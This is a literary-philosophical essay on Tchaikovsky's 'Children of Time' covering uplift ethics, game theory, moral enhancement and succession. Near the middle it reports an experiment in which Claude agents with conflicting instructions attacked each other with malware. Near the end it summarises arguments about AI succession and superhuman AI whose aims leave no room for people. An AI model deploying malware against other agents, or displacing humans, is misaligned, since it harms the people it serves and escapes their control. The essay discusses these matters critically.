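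The Fabian of that period belongs to a powerful Portia, who values him. He points out that the city would investigate the killing of even the lowest-ranking female, but that anyone who killed him would be guilty only of annoying Portia, and she assures him that she would be very annoyed. After narrowly escaping death among the destitute males at the foot of the city, he asks her to think of them as well, because a dozen geniuses could be dying there every day without anyone finding out. Portia replies that males of real quality would rise by their own merits and that this is the way things are, and Fabian answers that things are the way the spiders make them.

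Fabian invents a general way of reprogramming ants, far quicker and more flexible than the existing methods, and offers it to Portia if she will support rights for males. When she refuses, he uses it to free the imprisoned astronomer Bianca, and they escape together to Seven Trees, where he turns Great Nest's own ants against its army. He then tells the city's leaders that he cannot hold them to their bargain, but that any city that grants males equal rights will have his services. Some of his fellow males are already outside the walls with the Understanding, and will take it elsewhere if the leaders kill him. The leaders nearly come to blows, but narrowly decide to accept his terms out of self-interest.

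Understandings give Fabian the power to bargain for equality, though the idea of equality doesn't come from them. He and his followers carry the secret of his technique for controlling ants in their bodies, so the city cannot take it without their help. His moral argument fails with Portia and would probably have failed in Seven Trees without the ants. After his murder, his followers keep control of the technique and spread it from city to city, which gives other places a practical reason to treat males better.

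Equality doesn't remove the old instincts. Generations later, a Portia and a Fabian are launching a satellite from a balloon when she collapses, and they have too little oxygen left for both of them. He performs the courtship dance, knowing that her unconscious body will respond by killing and eating him. Males once had no choice about dying this way, but he chooses it so that the air will last long enough to save her. When Portia wakes up, she refuses for a long time to believe what he did.

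Smus finds the males' story a bit heavy-handed, a blend of the human movements for abolition and women's suffrage. Tchaikovsky more or less concedes this in his essay, saying that the spiders' history mirrors ours at times because he is, to his regret, only human. This value clearly comes from him, although no one in the story gives it to the spiders.

### Kern changes her mind

The picture that corrects Kern almost fails as well. Bianca sends an image from the Sky Nest, and Kern recognizes it as an image but can't read it, because it is ordered in a spiral, which is obvious only to a spider. Bianca finally sends the formulae for the spiral, and Kern sees a city of tangled lines full of spiders, with a message identifying them as the senders.

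Kern's thoughts show how badly she had misread the earlier conversations. Everyone had told her that monkeys would be the easy first step, close enough to people to understand. When the creatures she was talking to turned out to be so strange, she blamed their intelligence. Now she decides that the spiders are her children whatever their form, because they come from Earth, and she begins to listen to them instead of lecturing.

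Kern tells the spiders that they are not what anyone planned, but adds, "you are my experiment, and you are a success". When they later ask why she made them, she says their purpose is whatever they choose, then suggests surviving, growing and seeking to understand.

Whether Kern has passed on her values or changed her standard to fit the result depends on which of her original standards is applied. She promised her backers servants and wanted new life in her own image, and the spiders are neither. But she also wanted to see what would evolve if left alone, and hoped that Earth's life would survive in as many forms as possible. The spiders meet those two standards very well. Fisch puts most weight on her wish for a mirror image of humanity, while Reboil has her remember that the project was meant to produce minds unlike human ones. Both wishes are in the opening chapter.

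So Kern doesn't invent a new standard, but after generations of pressing the spiders to meet other standards, she chooses the ones they happen to meet. There is little sign that she gave them her values. They share her curiosity, but they were curious before they heard from her, and their ancestors were exploratory hunters before the virus reached them. They haven't picked up her contempt for almost everyone. If anything, the spiders change Kern more than she changes them.

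Her verdict is weak evidence that the project worked, because a maker who can pick the standard afterwards can easily call the result a success. Her response is still better than insisting on monkeys, and it lets her give the spiders a warning they can understand.

### Should anyone uplift animals?

Some people think that humans have a duty to do something like what Kern did. IEET's *All Together Now* (2021), an essay by the transhumanist George Dvorsky, treats the question, like the campaign for great apes' rights, as part of a gradual widening of moral concern. Dvorsky writes that the aim is better lives, because cleverer animals could manage themselves and their surroundings and would gain the things humans value. Dvorsky (2006) supports this with an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their place in it.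 On this argument, if you might turn out to be a chimpanzee, you would want the chance of a richer mind.

In *Do animals have a bad life?* (2018), the philosopher Michael Hauskeller rejects the assumption that an animal's life is necessarily worse than a human's. He argues that any objective goods are relative to a species, so a chimpanzee has its own and lacks nothing by missing ours. Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* similarly objects that uplift treats human culture as superior and therefore compulsory. Hauskeller's argument counts against a duty to rescue animals from their own natures, but it doesn't show that uplift is wrong, because an uplifted animal would have a new nature and new goods.

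Another difficulty is that an animal cannot consent to uplift. Reason's *Humanizing Animals* replies that no human consents to being born with a particular level of intelligence either. That reply suits the novel because the virus acts mainly through offspring. The first Portia does not become a person, and her descendants never existed in any other form. The same article reports Francis Fukuyama's fear that biotechnologists would create slave chimpanzees with the minds of ten-year-old boys, which is uncomfortably close to Kern's pitch to her backers.

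The spiders' history also complicates the promise of better lives. Uplift gave them astronomy and friendship, but it also made their deaths matter more to them. An ordinary male jumping spider presumably has no plans for the future when it is eaten, but Fabian's destitute males do, and they know what is likely to happen to them. Dvorsky needs to address whether the lives of later generations justify what earlier ones go through in the centuries before them.

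It also matters who does the uplifting, and Tchaikovsky has become harsher about these people. The makers in *Children of Strife* are five people on an illicit terraforming venture who chance upon an extraordinary living world. He told Knych's group they were "terrible, terrible people" who ruin it, because a brilliant innovation is worth little in the hands of people without imagination. They might have revived Earth together, but then they would have had to share it. He compared them with oligarchs who would rather settle Mars than repair Earth because they could own Mars.

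Kern looks better beside them. Jelic, in *Review of Children of Strife* (2026), contrasts her with Hartmand, one of the five, who just wants to be a merciless god, whereas Kern treasures her creations more than she does humans. The review wrongly places Kern's virus on a planet from the second novel, but this contrast is fair. Jelic also comes close to the question of values in AI when she observes that the makers have copied themselves into their worlds as AI, taking their good and bad aspirations with them. Copying preserves a maker's values by preserving the maker, but it leaves open how to give good values to a new mind.

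David Brin, who has written novels about uplift, answers that question without drawing on Tchaikovsky's book. His blog post *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (Brin, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions. Nobody had told the agents about one another, and they mistook each other for saboteurs and fought back with malware. Brin concludes that AIs will stay benign only if they compete under clear incentives and hold one another accountable. Fabian's success is a partial parallel, since he wins rights by making rival cities compete for his services. But the cities compete during a war, and Brin has a more orderly kind of competition in mind.

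The spiders turn out well because Tchaikovsky decided that they should, so their success is no evidence that a real project of this kind would go well. Sundarram admires how each episode prepares for the ending, but real history isn't plotted. Even in the story the spiders nearly failed, because the same virus also produced the ants, which had no values and almost overran the spiders' cities. For *Children of Strife* Tchaikovsky chose worse makers and a ruined world. He told Knych's group that those makers are partly a satire on himself and his profession, since a writer also has a world at his disposal and fills it with disasters.

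## How the spiders end the war with their makers

When the *Gilgamesh* returns, its passengers have nowhere else to live, and the spiders already live on the planet. The passengers belong to the species that created the spiders, though they did not create them themselves, and the spiders know of them as giants from legend. Neither side easily recognises the other's speech, because spiders talk by shuffling their feet, plucking at webs and waving their palps, the short limbs beside the mouth, while humans make sounds. Fisch argues that the two live in such different sensory worlds that they can't tell when the other is trying to communicate. The spiders took their one human captive for an animal. An offer to negotiate does reach the *Gilgamesh* on its second visit, but the crew find it hard to believe that spiders can think, and they attack.

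### The ant war

The spiders had already fought one enemy they could not talk to, a huge ant colony that was spreading across their lands and destroying their cities. The ants were by then about a foot long, made fire from acids in their bodies and fitted metal blades to their jaws. In a passage that Sundarram copied out, Tchaikovsky compares a colony to a difference engine, a mechanical calculator, and writes that it has no hive mind. It keeps expanding because expanding has worked so far.

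The spiders fight the ants by disrupting the chemical signals that direct them. According to TV Tropes' *Awesome / Children of Time (2015)*, a fan-written page, one of the spiders named Bianca invents a "null scent" that wipes out an ant's instructions. Portia and her companions have to carry it into the enemy fortress, which is made of living ants, and release it at exact positions. The spiders can then give those ants new instructions.

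The spiders use this method only on the colony's outlying parts and raiding forces. Reprogramming the main colony would destroy its ability to invent things, which they want to keep. Instead they campaign for years and lose many lives until cooperation is the colony's best option. It then changes sides "without acrimony or resentment".

Fisch sees the outcome as a relationship in which both species develop, and he thinks Tchaikovsky takes care to keep the word "use" from suggesting exploitation. Sundarram wrote "Slavery" beside a passage about ant colonies that labour for Great Nest without knowing who controls them. Both seem to go too far. If the ants really have no consciousness, the spiders can hardly wrong them by putting them to work, but they can't have much of a partnership with them either. The ants are more like machinery that the spiders captured. Humans are conscious, so treating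 them the same way raises questions that the ant war did not.

### The altered virus

Kern wants the spiders to kill the humans. Tsai (2021) points out in *A War Between Natural and Unnatural Life* that Tchaikovsky explains this by calling her "only human" in wanting to fire back after the *Gilgamesh* opens fire. The spiders overrule her. They ask how to trap and use the humans instead of how to destroy them, and what barrier makes the humans want to destroy spiders.

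The spiders conclude that humans lack the sense of kinship that the original nanovirus gave the spiders. They study how mammals' brains work and rebuild part of the virus to give humans that sense. Aboard the *Gilgamesh*, they use darts and an airborne agent to send the rebuilt virus straight to the brain, though the crew kill and maim a great many spiders first. The infected humans convulse and collapse, then wake up unable to see the spiders as monsters.

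The infection also leads the spiders to see infected humans as kin, because carriers of the virus can sense it in one another. The infected humans see the spiders the same way.

Fisch treats the ant war as the model for this, and the two are closely alike. But the spiders had used both incentives and rewriting on the ants, and they choose rewriting for the humans. They do it far more delicately, leaving the humans their memories, skills and personalities, whereas the ants lost all their instructions.

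### Would spiders escape the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Tchaikovsky explains the spiders' choice with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Two players who care only about their own score will therefore both defect and get 1 each, even though they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated. In the war, cooperating would mean sharing the planet, and defecting would mean trying to wipe out the other side.

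Tchaikovsky writes that the spiders have puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma, but that they would not accept "two prisoners incapable of communication" as a given. They would treat the dilemma as a Gordian knot and cut through it.

Communication alone is not enough, however. The crew of the *Gilgamesh* received an offer to talk and fired anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who can talk can promise to cooperate, but their promises don't change the payoffs, so a player who believes the other's promise still does best by breaking their own. People in experiments do cooperate much more often after talking, as David Sally found in a 1995 review, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Presumably many of them dislike breaking their word or come to care about the other person, so they want more than points.

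What the spiders actually do is change what the players want. Suppose each side adds to its own payoff the other side's payoff multiplied by *w*, a number that measures how much it cares. At *w* = 0 it cares only about itself, and at *w* = 1 it values the other side as much as itself. Each side's choices are then worth this much to it:

| | The other side shares | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
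| **Share** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Attack** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Sharing is better against a side that shares if 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, which means *w* must be above 2/3. It is better against a side that attacks if 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, which means *w* must be above 1/4. So sharing is the better choice whatever the other side does once *w* exceeds 2/3, and attacking is always better when *w* is below 1/4. In between, each side does best by attacking a neighbour that shares and sharing with one that attacks.

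Both sides have to change. If the spiders' *w* is 0.8 and the humans' is still 0, the spiders share, the humans attack, and the humans get 5 points while the spiders get nothing. The spiders wouldn't want to fight back, because they would value the humans' gain at 4 and a mutual war at only 1.8. The altered virus prevents this exploitation because it works in both directions.

Two-thirds is a high threshold, though. Few people care that much about strangers, and the spiders don't always care that much about each other. Great Nest and Seven Trees went to war even though everyone in both cities carried the original virus. For much of the spiders' history, empathy didn't prevail, although Tchaikovsky writes that it "conquers all, in the end".

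The payoffs may also be wrong for this story. In the last chapter the spiders learn about metal, electricity and fusion drives from the humans, improve on what they learn and teach it to the humans' children, while humans contribute ideas to the spiders' biotechnology. If sharing was worth 6 to each side, more than having the planet to itself, neither would have had a reason to betray a partner it trusted. The problem would then have been fear, which communication can reduce. Tchaikovsky's remark makes more sense for that game, but nobody on the *Gilgamesh* knew how well sharing would turn out.

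### Mercy and the social contract

Fisch reads the ending as a new kind of social contract. Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both tried to justify political authority by imagining people living without it, in a "state of nature". Hobbes thought such people would be at war with one another and would submit to a ruler for safety. Hobbes's ruler would change the payoffs above by punishing defectors. If attacking always brought a penalty of more than 2 points, sharing would be the better choice for both sides, without any change in how much either cares about the other.

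Rousseau thought people had a natural pity, a dislike of seeing others suffer that comes before reasoning and that even animals show. Fisch finds the same idea in the novel's penultimate chapter, "Quality of Mercy". The spiders show mercy by trying to reach the humans instead of killing them, and the virus then makes the humans merciful too. The political scientist Bruce Jennings had already based a social contract between people and the Earth on Rousseau's pity. Fisch thinks Tchaikovsky goes further, because Jennings asks humans to recognise the importance of other life, whereas in the novel they have to stop being human in the old sense.

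Fisch emphasizes the moment when a spider corners Mason, who is holding Lain's stick. Mason thinks he could smash the spider and "be human in that last moment", but he holds back, and Fisch believes this allows him to become something else. His restraint does him credit, but it can't explain the peace, since the virus works just as well on people who kept shooting until they fell.

"Contract" is also an odd word for what happens, because the humans don't agree to anything. Fisch admits that Tchaikovsky never uses the term, and says the virus binds people through mutual recognition rather than a bargain. Fabian's deal with Seven Trees is much closer to a contract, because both sides knew the terms and could have refused.

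Other readers are less troubled by how the peace comes about. In *A review of “Children of Time,” by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, the novelist Sue Burke writes that "our better natures triumph", which is true of the spiders, although the humans get their better nature from a dart. In *Reimagining What It Means to be Human* (Reactor, 2024), the literary scholar Christian Haines sees an alternative to conflict and tolerance, a symbiosis in which the two species invent a new way of living. The blog post *Story Pile* describes the mechanism more closely, with humanity "infected with its own ideology".

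### What the sequel does to the peace

In *We Are Going on an Adventure*, a review of *Children of Ruin*, Canavan (2019) writes that the infection changes the humans' thinking just enough for them to see the wisdom of peace. He then shows how the second novel endangers that peace with the alien microbe that Kern eventually persuades to talk to other creatures instead of devouring them. Before the crew of humans and spiders arrives, the microbe has infected earlier explorers and taken over their brains. It speaks as "We" and wants to spread until it has turned everything in the universe into itself. It tries to explain this to its victims by cheerfully saying, "We are going on an adventure."

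Canavan sees the organism as a hostile reflection of the visitors' own urge to explore. He compares it to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb other species by force, and cites the critic Mark Bould's remark that the Borg's aim is either the opposite of the Federation's or exactly the same. The intelligent octopuses who live in the system see little difference between the visitors and the organism. They regard the visitors as monsters with dangerous technology who may bring the infection back into space, and they attack them.

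The organism resembles the spiders' virus, though Canavan doesn't compare them. Both enter the brain without permission and end a conflict by changing one of the parties. The virus leaves separate people who can still disagree, and the two species spend a wary generation getting used to each other, whereas the organism leaves only itself. The second book ends with persuasion instead. Canavan is hopeful because Tchaikovsky's characters can learn, unlike the Borg or the Federation. The organism learns because someone gives it a reason, which nobody gave the humans on the *Gilgamesh*.

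### Changing minds without consent

The chapter title "Quality of Mercy" comes from *The Merchant of Venice*, where Shakespeare's Portia says that the quality of mercy "is not strained", meaning that nobody can force it. Tchaikovsky's spiders do force it, by altering the humans' minds without asking, using a method that the humans take for murder.

Philosophers have debated a similar idea called moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biological means to make people behave better. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that improving technology will let smaller and smaller groups cause enormous harm, while human altruism remains what it was when people lived in small bands. They thought that if a safe way to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice ever existed, it should probably be compulsory, like schooling. Parker Crutchfield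 went further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), arguing that a compulsory programme would better respect people's freedom and equality if it were kept secret from them.

John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people need the "freedom to fall". If somebody can't do wrong, their good behaviour is no longer a choice and deserves no credit. Tchaikovsky's definition of empathy is open to this objection because he calls it a "sheer inability" to regard others as anything but people.

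Savulescu and Persson replied that a more empathetic person is not less free. Many people already find cruelty unthinkable, and nobody thinks they lack freedom. This reply fits the novel fairly well. The infected humans can no longer see spiders as vermin, but they can still choose to do wrong. People often hurt those they know to be people, and the spiders have had a similar sense of kinship for thousands of years and can still murder one another.

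Harris's objection is therefore weaker here than the simpler objection that the humans' minds were their own. The humans' later contentment doesn't settle the matter, because the infection helped to produce it. Anyone who had secretly made another person agree with them could also point to that person's contentment.

The obvious defence is that the alternative was extermination. The humans had come to take the planet and were already shooting. If the spiders were entitled to kill them in self-defence, it seems strange to deny them the right to do something much less harmful. Most of the crew would presumably rather be made fond of spiders than be killed. Tsai adds that people tend to assume the natural state of things works well, when in this story unaltered humanity has wrecked its own world and is about to start another war of extermination.

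This defence is good but incomplete. Nearly all of the half a million people aboard were asleep and had attacked nobody. As a third option, the spiders could in principle have used darts that only stunned the crew, taken the ship and negotiated from strength, much as they had once manoeuvred the ant colony into an alliance. That would have been Hobbes's solution, with the spiders as the ruler. But it would have meant guarding a huge number of frightened people, perhaps for generations, and one successful revolt could have restarted the war. The infection was probably the safer choice for both species, and the emergency may be enough to justify it, though it would be much harder to justify for a government that had time to ask for consent.

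### Would it have been a loss if the spiders had inherited the world?

If the spiders had taken Kern's advice, the last half a million humans would have died, leaving the spiders as humanity's only successors. Those deaths would have been terrible whoever came afterwards, but it is less clear whether a future with spiders and no humans would be worse than one with humans.

People now argue about this in connection with AI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable. Sutton argued that nobody can make the whole world agree to stop, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard such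 beings as their offspring and take pride in them. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, wants only a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. Faggella thinks it should be conscious and able to keep developing.

Neither Sutton nor Faggella was discussing Tchaikovsky, so applying their views to the spiders is only a comparison. Kern does what Sutton recommends when she decides that the spiders are her children. But Sutton's argument is mostly about what will happen, and a successor isn't good just because it will win. The ants, for example, were beating the spiders and kept inventing new tools and castes, so they met Faggella's condition about development. But they had no consciousness, so if they had won, the planet would have had fire, metal and industry with nobody to enjoy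 them. Unlike the spiders' victory, that would have been a loss by almost any standard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case against in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which also doesn't depend on the novel. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without being able to choose what the systems will want, and that a superhuman AI would probably end up with strange aims that left no room for people. In an interview with Faggella, Yudkowsky described a good future as one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, which doesn't require human bodies. The spiders could qualify, since they are conscious and curious, and by the end of the novel the females have mostly stopped eating their mates. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether a non-human successor could be good than about how likely a good one is.

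Some people would prefer a human future even if humanity's successor were excellent. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for taking this view. The blog post *Adrian Tchaikovsky, Children of Ruin* (2026) draws on Tchaikovsky's sequel. The blogger opposes language models and intends to keep doing so, but worried while reading about the octopuses' world that this might be "a species-ist fixation" on things that matter only to humans. The worry seems misplaced, because someone can accept that an intelligent octopus matters as much as a person and still object to what companies are doing with language models. Similarly, the sleepers on the *Gilgamesh* had a claim to go on living that didn't depend on humans being better than spiders.
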